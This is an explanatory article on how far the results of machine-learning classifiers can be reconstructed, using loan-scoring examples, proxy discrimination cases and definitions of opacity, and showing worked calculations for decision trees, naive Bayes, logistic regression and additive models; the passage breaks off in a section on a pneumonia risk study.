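# Transparent and opaque machine learning: when a classifier's result can be reconstructed

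## Two classifiers that make the same mistake

A classifier is a procedure that assigns an input to one of several classes. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications into "grant" and "refuse", and mail services use them to separate spam from other messages. In machine learning, a computer program derives the procedure from examples. Classifiers produced this way differ greatly in how far a person can reconstruct a particular result. Reconstruction may mean running the classifier again, retracing its steps, giving the reasons for the result or finding the cause of an error. Researchers usually consider small decision trees and short formulas transparent in this respect, and large neural networks opaque.

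### The parts of a classifier

Take a bank that decides on small personal loans. Its classifier receives three features, which are measured properties of the applicant: monthly income in thousands, the number of recently missed payments, and years at the current address. It combines them in a formula:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years at address

The output is "grant" if the score reaches 5 and "refuse" otherwise. The numbers 2, −3 and 1 and the threshold of 5 are the classifier's parameters. An applicant with an income of 4, two missed payments and one year at her address scores 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, so the bank refuses her. Anyone who has the formula can see that the missed payments lowered her score by six points, and that with one fewer missed payment she would have scored 6 and received the loan.

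Training sets the classifier's parameters. Typically, a program starts from arbitrary values, then repeatedly computes results for past applications whose outcomes the bank knows and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the mismatch between results and outcomes. Inference is the use of the trained classifier on a new applicant, with the parameters fixed. A faulty result appears during inference, but its cause may be in the training.

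A decision tree uses a sequence of questions instead of the formula. For example, it might first check whether the applicant has missed more than one payment and, if so, whether her income is above 5. Each answer leads to another question or to a classification. Training selects the questions and the cut-off values.

A neural network repeats the formula many times. Each of its units, called neurons, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. According to the textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons*, from Dive into Deep Learning, the most popular such function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns all others into zero. The neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the features as input, each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the class.

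Without the non-linear step the layers would achieve nothing. Write x for the list of features, W₁ and W₂ for the weights of two successive layers, and b₁ and b₂ for their biases. As Dive into Deep Learning shows, two layers of plain weighted sums give

(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂ = x(W₁W₂) + (b₁W₂ + b₂),

which is a single weighted sum with different numbers in it. The non-linear step prevents this collapse. It allows a neuron to stay at zero for most applicants and to respond only to certain combinations, such as missed payments together with a low income.

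This flexibility increases the number of parameters. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, trained several networks on an invented welfare benefit. The smallest had 64 features, one intermediate layer of 12 neurons and one output, for a total of 793 weights and biases. Each feature enters 12 different sums before the network produces a result. Today's language models, which are neural networks that process text, are considered small if they have seven or eight billion parameters.

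### The bank that could not see race

A thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known illustration of what this difference means for an auditor. It was public by 2011, when Pendleton's blog post *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* described it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, they imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm never receives the applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. When the bank tests the system on ten genuine applicants whom a separate human panel judged about equally qualified, it approves the white applicants and rejects the black applicants.

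If the classifier is a decision tree or a Bayesian network (a diagram of named quantities, with arrows showing how they depend on each other and a table of probabilities for each), an auditor may be able to discover the cause. In the example, the classifier uses address information to mark down people who were born or once lived in predominantly poor areas. If black applicants come from such areas more often than white applicants, a former address provides much of the information about race that the bank had left out. In a small tree, the auditor can trace the rejected applications through each question and find that a question about address separates them from the accepted ones.

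A complicated neural network could contain the same dependence and produce the same ten verdicts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that with such a network it may prove "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" the algorithm arrives at them. Many neurons each combine the address with income, debts and the other inputs in a weighted sum, and later layers combine those results again. The auditor can print every weight without finding one that represents "former address counts against you".

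An auditor can still experiment on such a network from outside. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small language models this way. The study used real American mortgage applications to build 8,373 pairs with identical applicant finances but different neighbourhoods. The neighbourhoods differed in local income relative to the metropolitan area and in the minority share of the population. The prompts never stated the applicant's race. Three of the four models rejected the version from the minority neighbourhood significantly more often, with a gap of up to 20.6 percentage points. The fourth showed almost no gap in its decisions.

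The experiment resembles the imagined case, but the models had more demographic information than the bank's algorithm because the prompt included the minority share. The prompts also lacked credit scores, so the neighbourhood fields may have affected the result more than they would in a full application. The method shows that these fields change the result. It does not locate the computation responsible, and it depends on the auditor suspecting the right fields beforehand.

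Not every opaque classifier makes this mistake either. In a test with 1,500 pairs of invented loan applications, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT approved 27.27% of applicants with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that some models tended to favour minority applicants.

In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, as the state reported in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The company's first classifier for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, a table of variables and points much like the formula above. One variable, which the company used until September 2017, was the average rate at which borrowers from the applicant's college defaulted on their loans. The Massachusetts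 Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest denied the allegations. Investigators can point to a specific variable in a scorecard, and the company can delete it. But the state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects, and a readable table helps only if someone checks it for such effects.

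### Where the cause of an error can lie

Saying that a model "used the address" names a feature, which is only part of a cause. A wrong result can come from the input, a parameter, the training data, the training objective, or a change in the world since training.

A mistake caused by a wrong input is the easiest to deal with. For example, a clerk types an income of 400 where the applicant wrote 4,000, and a classifier that works correctly turns down a creditworthy applicant. The bank can find the error by checking the record against the application, whatever kind of model it uses.

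A wrong parameter gives a correct input the wrong weight. People selected the variables and weights in Earnest's scorecard, hypothesizing that these would predict default. If the state's account is right, the fault was a number that somebody chose. In most machine learning, training sets the numbers, so the search for the cause extends to the training data.

Bench-Capon's experiment shows how bad training data can produce an error that ordinary testing misses. His invented benefit helped pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital, and it had six conditions. One was pensionable age, 60 for women and 65 for men. Another required the hospital to be within a certain distance for an in-patient and beyond it for an out-patient. A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. The three networks trained on these cases were right between 98.75% and 99.25% of the time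 on fresh cases of the same kind. Bench-Capon then varied age and sex while keeping the other five conditions satisfied. Two networks treated applicants of nearly any age as eligible, and the third set the age threshold far too low. All three ignored the distance condition.

This happened because of how he had generated the ineligible cases. Each of the six conditions had 200 cases designed to fail it, but the other values in those cases were random, so most of them failed several conditions at once. A network that checks only four of the conditions rejects the 800 cases designed to fail one of those four. Of the remaining 400, about half also fail the first of the four conditions, half of the rest fail the second, and so on. The four checks therefore reject about 200 + 100 + 50 + 25 = 375 of them, which leaves only 25 of the 2,400 cases misclassified, an accuracy of about 99%. On test cases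 that failed exactly one condition, the same networks were only 72% to 77% accurate.

Better training examples corrected much of this. Bench-Capon retrained the networks on ineligible cases that each failed a single condition, and the two that trained successfully scored about 98% on the harder test. The age limits they learned were still fifteen years too low, at 45 for women and 50 for men. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment with modern tools and again found accuracies of about 99%, but results close to chance on tests that isolated the age or distance condition. With 50,000 training cases of the original kind, overall accuracy rose to 99.8%, while accuracy on the isolated tests reached only 60% to 67%. The researchers in both experiments could recognise the fault because they had written the rules themselves, whereas a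 bank has no list of the conditions that determine whether a loan will be repaid.

A badly chosen goal does harm even when the data are accurate. A lender wants to know who will repay, but it may train a classifier to predict whom its staff approved in the past, because those records are at hand. Such a classifier could be perfectly accurate at predicting approvals while reproducing the staff's whims. The Massachusetts complaint against Earnest alleges something similar, that the company designed a later model, in part or in whole, to replicate decisions from an earlier product that the state considered arbitrary and unfair.

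The last possibility is that the classifier was correct when it was trained but no longer is. If parliament raised the pensionable age, a network trained under the old law would keep applying the old limit, even though its inputs were accurate and its training data had been correct at the time. Change can also bring in applicants unlike anyone in the training records. *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications* (Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann, 2008) illustrates the danger with a classifier that separates two groups of points acceptably well but changes its decision arbitrarily in a region that contains no data. A person can see this on a plot of two features, but such regions are more likely and much harder to find when there are many features.

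An auditor can learn less from the transparent classifier in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story than it first appears. Several histories could explain why its decision tree includes a question about former addresses. Past loan officers may have refused people from certain districts, so that the model learned their prejudice from the records. Or borrowers from those districts may have defaulted more often during a recession that has since ended. The tree shows the auditor which question to investigate, but the answer has to come from the bank's records of how it trained the model.

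### The view before 2015 and its caveats

People distinguished readable from unreadable models before deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, spread in the 2010s. In 1993 Bench-Capon reported that critics objected to neural networks as black boxes. His own inspection supported them, since nothing in the raw weights indicated that an applicant's sex mattered more than some of the 52 irrelevant features he had added as noise. In *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, Whitby (1996) called software built on neural networks or genetic algorithms (programs that breed solutions by random variation and selection) "inscrutable", almost by definition. One could test it on a number of cases and know that it worked, but would typically never know exactly how.

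In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI, gathered such statements in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He found a consensus hard to identify, so he presented one common view. On this view, testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, and inspecting its workings allows further checks. Logic-based programs, whose knowledge consists of explicit statements, tend to be open to inspection, but many of the most useful methods are not.

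Muehlhauser drew heavily on Nusser's Magdeburg dissertation, *Robust learning in safety-related domains* (2009). Nusser reported that engineers in safety-related fields distrusted neural networks, even those that were highly accurate on the available data, because nobody could prove that they would perform well on all possible inputs. This argument ties transparency to reliability, which is a separate claim from saying that some models are easier to read.

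Muehlhauser attached three caveats, each of which applies to the loan case. One concerns scale. A logical system with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he doubted this would hold at 100,000 of each. At that size, one can at least query the Bayesian network for its estimate of a given quantity. A similar doubt applies to trees. If a tree has thousands of branches and the address appears in hundreds of them, each time combined with other features, the auditor can no longer point to a single question.

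He also doubted whether families of methods are the right categories, since a logic-based system and a Bayesian network can in principle express the same probabilistic model. He noted that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is not necessarily clearer than a large neural network. The auditor in the story succeeds because some part of the model is labeled "address", and using a particular type of method doesn't guarantee that such labels exist.

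Some of a system's transparency may come from the user interface rather than the model. In the Earnest case, the state alleged that employees who declined an application by hand had to pick the reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times, the menu allegedly lacked educational variables that the company's models used, so employees picked another reason and sent that to the applicant. The state also alleged that when an automatic generator of reasons failed, the application went to an employee who had to work out the reasons "without insight as to why the model declined the application".

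## What "transparent" and "opaque" mean

People use "reconstructing a result" to mean four different things. Suppose an employee has to find out why a model declined an application. She can run the model again on the same data to see whether it declines again, work through the calculation herself, or look for the reasons, meaning which facts about the applicant made the difference and how. If she suspects that the decision was wrong, she can also look for the fault that produced it. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next.

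### Four ways to reconstruct a result

Anyone with a model's parameters, its input and a computer that behaves as it did before can rerun the model without understanding it. For example, anyone with suitable hardware can rerun a published language model with eight billion parameters, but nobody can retrace its calculations by hand. The model performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each word or word fragment it processes. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 2,500 years to process a single fragment.

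Occasionally a person can follow the program and still not reproduce its output. The philosopher of science Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, gives the example of telescopes on high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays flip single bits and corrupt the data. If a flipped bit changed a loan score, the bank's formula would still be readable, but the employee and the computer would both get a different number from the one the applicant received if they redid the calculation.

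Retracing a classifier's calculation does not necessarily reveal the reasons for its result. The smallest of Bench-Capon's welfare-benefit networks has 793 parameters and needs 768 multiplications for its intermediate layer and 12 for its output. A patient person could finish these in a little over two hours and confirm the result. She would still have to interpret the weights, and Bench-Capon himself could not see from them that an applicant's sex mattered more than noise.

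*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) describes an extreme case in a thought experiment. "Super-scientist Susan" knows every relevant computation in a large computer simulation and has checked each one. She may know that a variable exceeded 1 at a certain step, and know all the values one step earlier, without grasping which of those values were responsible. She may also be unable to tell from her knowledge of the actual run what would have happened if one computation had gone differently, although she could calculate it. This gap is easy to overlook in the three-term loan formula, because recalculating takes a few seconds.

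A correct reason for a result may not reveal the cause of an error. After the clerk's typing error, the formula still gives the correct reason for the refusal, that the recorded income was too low, but the mistake is in the record. People can also find the cause of an error without being able to read the model. By testing altered applicants rather than interpreting weights, Bench-Capon traced his networks' faulty age limits to the way he had generated the ineligible cases. Creel reports a similar discovery in cosmology, where scientists found coding errors previously unknown to the field by running the same model in two standard software packages and comparing the results.

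### Secrecy, unfamiliarity and scale

Some obstacles to reconstruction have little to do with the model. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) separates three forms of opacity. A company or state may keep an algorithm secret, or the people it affects may lack the technical education to read it. The third form arises from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which people apply them, and it remains even when an expert has all the files.

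Suppose a lender scores applicants with five lines of addition and keeps those lines secret. Its staff can retrace any score in a minute, but a refused applicant cannot even rerun the calculation. Whether this scorecard is opaque depends on which of Burrell's forms of opacity is meant. Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise to study the opacity that troubles skilled users, and on that approach the scorecard is as transparent as a model can be. The applicant still has a complaint, and publishing the scorecard would resolve most of it.

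An Austrian case raised the legal question of how far disclosing an algorithm remedies opacity. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Swiss banking-law site CDBF, the Vienna administrative court ruled that she should receive, among other things, the data used in the score and the mathematical formula behind it. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the judgment, adds that a detailed step-by-step account is not enough either, and that the court preferred the more practical approach of showing the customer how changes in particular data would have altered her score.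 The judges thus required reasons and did not accept the means to rerun or retrace the calculation as a substitute. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the competing interests.

### Following the calculation

Most other definitions concern experts who have full access. In his influential paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He divided transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. Simulatability, the strictest of the three, requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the result.

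Lipton noted that this can mean two things for a decision tree, because the whole tree can grow much faster than the path from its first question to a decision. In an evenly balanced tree of 100,000 nodes where every question has two answers, about 16 questions decide any application, but reading the whole tree at five seconds per node would take about 139 hours. An employee can therefore retrace each refusal without learning how the tree treats applicants in general. For such reasons, Lipton argued that trees, rule lists and linear formulas are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

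Creel objects to any definition on which tracing one path is enough. A large program might have one easy path, such as one that ends immediately in an error message, but nobody would call the program transparent for that reason. Tracing every path would be a better standard, but a person could do that, or know that she had done it, only with a map of how the program's parts work together. Creel concludes that knowing those relations matters most. The objection is fair against anyone who wants to vouch for the whole tree, but a refused applicant who wants to contest one decision may need only her 16 questions.

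The older concept of epistemic opacity comes from work on computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines it relative to an agent and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to someone while she doesn't know every element of it that is relevant to knowledge. It is essentially opaque if, given her nature, she could never know them all. The secret scorecard is opaque to the applicant now but could later stop being so, whereas the calculations in a large network are essentially opaque to humans.

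It is hard to say which elements of a computation are "relevant". Beisbart points out that one can divide the same computation coarsely or finely. A scientist can know the outcomes of a few large stages, and a simulation divided this way no longer seems opaque. She cannot know the outcome of every individual addition, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. The 100,000-node tree raises the same problem, since the relevant elements may be the 16 questions on one path or all the questions in the tree. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition covers Susan's case, which a definition based on known or checked steps leaves out.

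### What the parts mean and what the whole computes

Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A tree node that reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this standard, but a linear formula with anonymous or heavily processed inputs does not, however short it is. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of networks, which can work with nearly raw data. He also warns that readable weights can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

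Creel distinguishes three levels at which an expert can know a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of a particular execution, including the hardware and the data. An expert can have any one of these without the others. For example, scientists may know the intended algorithm of a climate model, but years of local patches made just to get the software working can change what it actually computes. Knowing both the algorithm and the code would not be enough to detect the telescope's flipped bit.

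A neural network can be opaque in some respects even when all its parameters are published. Publication removes secrecy, and the code that multiplies the weights is usually short. Creel grants that, at least for smaller networks, an expert can trace how thousands of neurons respond to a new image and so know, in a sense, how the code carries out the algorithm. The expert still would not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. She lacks functional transparency because the procedure that training produced exists only as weights, and nobody has stated it as rules. The network also lacks decomposability. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that Humphreys later described this as representational opacity, meaning that the internal features a network constructs may correspond to quantities with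 no clear meaning for scientists in the field.

### How training led to the parameters

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even with data that nobody has yet seen. Deep learning offers no comparable guarantee. (Creel uses "algorithmic" for her functional transparency, which covers the learned procedure as well as the learning procedure, so the same word can refer to different things in the two works.)

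Two more recent pairs of terms distinguish the trained model from its training. Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He calls it training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from the training data. Boge's what-opacity concerns what the network has learned, and his how-opacity concerns how it changes in response to data. In Bench-Capon's experiment, the networks had learned to ignore the distance condition, which is an answer to Boge's "what" question. An answer to the "how" question would describe how successive adjustments of the weights led to this.

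Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, add the broader term learning opacity for a lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training, including how quickly training converges and what kind of solution it reaches. They stress that a network's designers have full access to this process and may still not understand it. An engineer could record every weight after every adjustment without learning why the weights developed as they did.

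A nearest-neighbour classifier separates the two sides of these pairs unusually well. It stores past cases and gives a new case the class of the most similar ones. Take the applicant from the loan example, with an income of 4, two missed payments and one year at her address, and suppose that the classifier consults her three closest predecessors:

| Past applicant | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Outcome |
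|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 | defaulted |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | defaulted |
| C | 5 | 2 | 1 | repaid |

Two of the three defaulted, so the bank refuses her. If the record is wrong and A in fact repaid, the majority changes and so does the decision. The result therefore traces directly back to the training data. But "you resemble A and B" is a thin explanation. It doesn't state how much a missed payment counts in general, and it depends on a choice of units that the applicant may never see. If income is measured in single units of currency instead of thousands, a difference of 1 becomes a difference of 1,000, and missed payments barely affect the distance. The whole search is also hard for a person to retrace. She can check three distances by hand, but to confirm that no other case was closer, she would have to measure the distance to every application in the archive.

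The various terms overlap a good deal once one asks what a person wants to know:

| Question | Terms that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Can she obtain the model and read it? | secrecy, technical illiteracy |
| Can she follow the steps? | simulatability, epistemic opacity |
| What do the parts mean, and what do they compute together? | decomposability, functional and structural transparency, representational opacity, inference-opacity, what-opacity |
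| How did training produce the model? | algorithmic transparency, training-opacity, how-opacity, learning opacity |
| What happened in this execution? | run transparency |

Terms in the same row are related but not synonymous. Finding the cause of an error doesn't have its own row because it may involve any of the rows, or something outside the computer, such as the clerk's typing.

### Transparent to whom, for what and how quickly

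Many of these definitions refer to a person, explicitly or implicitly. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) went furthest in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications, by including the audience in their definition of explainability. The details that make a model's functioning clear to a statistician may not make it clear to a customer.

Facchini and Termine argue in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that purpose matters as much as expertise. They report that researchers who model human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based systems, because a network can show how an architecture somewhat like the brain might process visual information. In their other example, a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease will probably find a decision tree and a neural network equally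 opaque, since neither helps explain the mechanism.

The biologist's complaint is reasonable, but it is about understanding the disease, not the tree. She can still follow the tree from a patient's mutations to its prediction, which she cannot do with the network. Facchini and Termine call her problem link opacity, and use access opacity for limited insight into the system. This distinction avoids the odd conclusion that a readable tree becomes opaque whenever a scientist uses it to study nature.

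Whether a process is opaque also depends on the time available. Following Humphreys, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) describes a process as opaque when the person who has to decide cannot survey its steps in time. It suggests treating opacity as a trade-off between the benefit of the output and the effort of the survey. An expert witness with a month to spare can read all 100,000 nodes of the tree, whereas a loan officer with ten minutes can follow a single path but not read the whole tree.

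Beisbart objects that if opacity depended entirely on an agent's interests, a process would stop being opaque to anyone who did not care about it. He suggests that talk of opacity without further qualification refers to human beings, or scientists, of average ability. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective but thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. People can therefore disagree about whether a network of 793 parameters is transparent, but not about one with eight billion. How many steps a result takes and whether the parts have stated meanings are facts about the model, and they limit what any person can do with it. We can therefore call a model transparent without naming an audience if ordinary specialists can retrace its results and its parts have stated meanings, as long as we specify the person, purpose and time wherever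 these would change the answer.

### Explanations from outside the model

A bank can also leave an opaque model unchanged and attach an explanation to its results. Lipton calls such explanations post-hoc. A separate method computes them after training, and they may be useful without revealing how the model works. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues make the same distinction. In their terms, a transparent model is understandable by itself, whereas post-hoc techniques explain models that are not.

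The form of an explanation does not show which kind it is. When the nearest-neighbour classifier lists applicants A, B and C, the list shows how it computed its result. One can produce a similar list for a neural network by finding past cases that cause similar activity in its neurons, a method that Lipton compares to a doctor citing case studies. But the network did not compute its result by looking up those cases. The list is an additional finding about the network, and someone has to show that the similarity is relevant to the result.

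Verbal explanations carry a greater risk of the same kind. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and another, trained on human players' explanations, produces explanations for them. These may sound plausible without describing how the first model chose. Lipton also cites reports that when officials attributed university admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality", those explanations often concealed racial or gender discrimination. If the state's allegations are right, the drop-down menu at Earnest had a similar effect.

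Some statements about an opaque model are still easy to verify. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have received the loan with an income of 5 instead of 4, anyone with access to the model can change the number and run it again. The statement can be true even if nobody understands any of the model's weights, and it is the kind of information that the European court recommended. But it doesn't explain how the model got from income to verdict, or whether income should have counted as it did. An auditor can compare a proposed reason directly with a transparent model's calculation, but with an opaque model she needs separate evidence that the two agree.

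## Models whose results can be reconstructed by hand

An auditor can make that direct comparison with four common kinds of model if the models are small. A decision tree sends each case down a path of conditions. Naive Bayes, logistic regression and generalized additive models add up one contribution per feature. The contributions come from simple counts in naive Bayes, fitted weights in logistic regression and fitted curves in additive models.

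### A path through a decision tree

The small loan tree checks missed payments and then income. An applicant with three missed payments and an income of 4 reaches a leaf, an end point with a class attached, in this case "refuse". The conditions along her path, more than one missed payment and an income of at most 5, are the reasons for the result. She can also see that an income above 5 would have led to a different leaf.

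The training program chooses the tree's questions by testing many candidates on past cases. A common measure for comparing them is the Gini index, the probability that two random draws from a group, with replacement, have different outcomes. If a share p of a group of loans defaulted, the index is 2p(1 − p). Suppose 24 of a bank's last 100 loans ended in default, which gives an index of 0.365. Of the 20 borrowers who had missed more than one payment, 16 defaulted, compared with 8 of the other 80. Splitting the loans by missed payments gives indexes of 0.32 for the 20 and 0.18 for the 80, a weighted average of 0.208. A question about time in the current job might divide the loans into 50 with 16 defaults and 50 with 8, which lowers the index only to 0.352. The program therefore puts the question about missed payments first. It repeats the search within each group until the groups are small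 or nearly uniform, and each leaf takes the majority class of its cases.

An auditor with the 100 records can redo this by counting, but she also has to know how heavily the programmers weighted each kind of mistake. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used a tree-building program that penalised a false prediction of death twice as heavily as a false prediction of survival. With a different ratio, the same records could have produced a different tree.

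A rule list is a decision tree whose questions form a single chain. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) reproduces one for stroke risk. Patients who meet none of its conditions reach the final "else" and receive a predicted risk of 8.7%.

### Evidence from counts

Unlike a tree, which uses only the features on an applicant's path, naive Bayes uses every feature for every applicant. It works with odds, here the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. If 100 of 1,000 past borrowers defaulted, the odds for a new applicant are 100 to 900, or 1/9, before the bank looks at her features. Suppose 60% of the defaulters had missed a payment on an earlier loan, compared with 20% of those who repaid. A missed payment multiplies the odds by 3. If 50% of the defaulters and 25% of those who repaid had been in their jobs for less than two years, a short time in the job multiplies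 the odds by 2. An applicant with both features has odds of 1/9 × 3 × 2 = 2/3, which is a probability of 0.4.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum with one entry per feature:

log-odds of default = ln(1/9) + ln 3 + ln 2 = −2.20 + 1.10 + 0.69 = −0.41

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, so a negative total means that repayment is more likely than default.

The method is "naive" because it assumes that the features are independent among defaulters and among those who repaid. Suppose the bank enters the missed payment twice, once from its own files and once as a "late payer" flag from a credit agency. The model then multiplies the odds by 3 twice, which raises them to 2 and the probability of default to 0.67. A bank that refuses everyone above 0.5 would turn this applicant away because it counted the same fact twice. If the sum is short, an auditor can spot the two identical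 entries of 1.10 and ask what they stand for.

The naive Bayes model that Cooper and colleagues built for pneumonia patients had 20 features and 136 parameters. A workstation of the time computed the parameters in about three minutes. Each parameter is one count divided by another, so anyone with the patient records can recompute a single parameter without computing the others.

### A weighted sum and a typing error

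Logistic regression also produces log-odds by addition, but a program fits all the weights together. Suppose that a bank's program has arrived at this formula:

log-odds of default = −3 + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.5 × years in job

The probability of default is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the log-odds. Each additional missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.8, or about 2.2, and each additional year in the job multiplies them by about 0.6.

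The fitting program adjusts the weights step by step until they make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Because the weights depend on each other, nobody can recompute one of them from a single pair of counts, but an auditor can check them all with sums in a spreadsheet. In a fit with no penalty on large weights, the predicted probabilities of all past borrowers add up to the number who actually defaulted. A similar balance holds for each feature. For example, when each borrower's missed payments are multiplied by that borrower's predicted probability of default, the total must equal the number of payments that the actual defaulters missed. If all these sums balance, the weights are the best fit to the data.

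An applicant with five missed payments and one year in her job asks for a loan. Her log-odds of default are 0.5, which is a probability of 0.62, so the bank refuses her. She complains, and an auditor writes out the sum that gives her log-odds.

| | As recorded | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Missed payments | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Years in job | −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 | −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 |
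| Log-odds of default | 0.5 | −2.7 |
| Probability of default | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Decision | refuse | grant |

The missed payments contribute 4.0, and nothing else in the sum raises the risk. The auditor therefore checks that entry against the applicant's payment history and finds that a clerk typed 5 instead of 1. With the correct number, the log-odds fall to −2.7 and the probability to 0.06, so the bank grants the loan.

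The auditor can use the formula to see how much the result depends on the 5, and so where to look first, but not to see that the 5 is wrong. With two features she could have checked both anyway, but with 46, ranking them by their effect on the result saves a good deal of work. The error came to light only because it changed the decision. If the clerk had typed 4, the log-odds would have been −0.3 and the bank would have granted the loan, so nobody would have had a reason to complain, even though the probability of default on file would have been 0.43 instead of 0.06.

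### One curve for each feature

In the bank's formula, the tenth missed payment adds 0.8 just as the first does. That may be unrealistic, since someone who has missed nine payments is hardly a different risk from someone who has missed ten. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a constant, x₁ and x₂ are the features, and f₁ and f₂ are their curves. The curve for missed payments could rise steeply from zero to two and then level off. To retrace a result, one reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds them up. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

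Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, describe how a popular version of the method learns its curves. They used it to predict where the ground moved sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The program starts with a constant, the log-odds of the overall share of sites where the ground moved. It computes the remaining error at each site and trains a tree with at most three leaves to reduce these errors using a single feature. It adds only a hundredth of the tree's output to the model, recomputes the errors and moves on to the next feature. After up to 5,000 rounds, it adds together all the trees for each feature. Since each tree depends on only one feature, the sum is a stepped curve over that feature, which can be used without looking at the individual trees.

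The program then subtracts from each curve its average over the training cases and adds that average to the constant. Otherwise, one could raise one curve by 1 and lower another by 1 without changing any prediction, so the height of a single curve would be arbitrary.

Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, whose values a reader can look up on a coloured grid. In a made-up example from Hsiao and colleagues, two curves contribute −0.36 and 0.13, and the pair contributes 0.25. With a constant of zero, the total is 0.02, which corresponds to a probability of 50.5%.

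A curve can look precise even where it is based on few data. To estimate the uncertainty, researchers usually retrain the model many times on random resamples of the data, which takes a lot of computation. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) changed the training procedure so that they could derive confidence intervals for each curve using an amount of computation that does not grow with the number of cases.

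### The asthma rule

The typing error put a wrong input into a sound model. A project from the mid-1990s provides a real case of a flawed model given correct inputs. Its researchers wanted to reduce the cost of medical care by predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of their datasets covered 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Its 46 features included age, blood pressure, laboratory results and findings from chest X-rays. The researchers trained models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients had died.

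*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. It measures accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one pneumonia dataset the neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on the 14,199 patients the gap was about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues used a different measure on these patients, the share of predicted survivors who died, and found that all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

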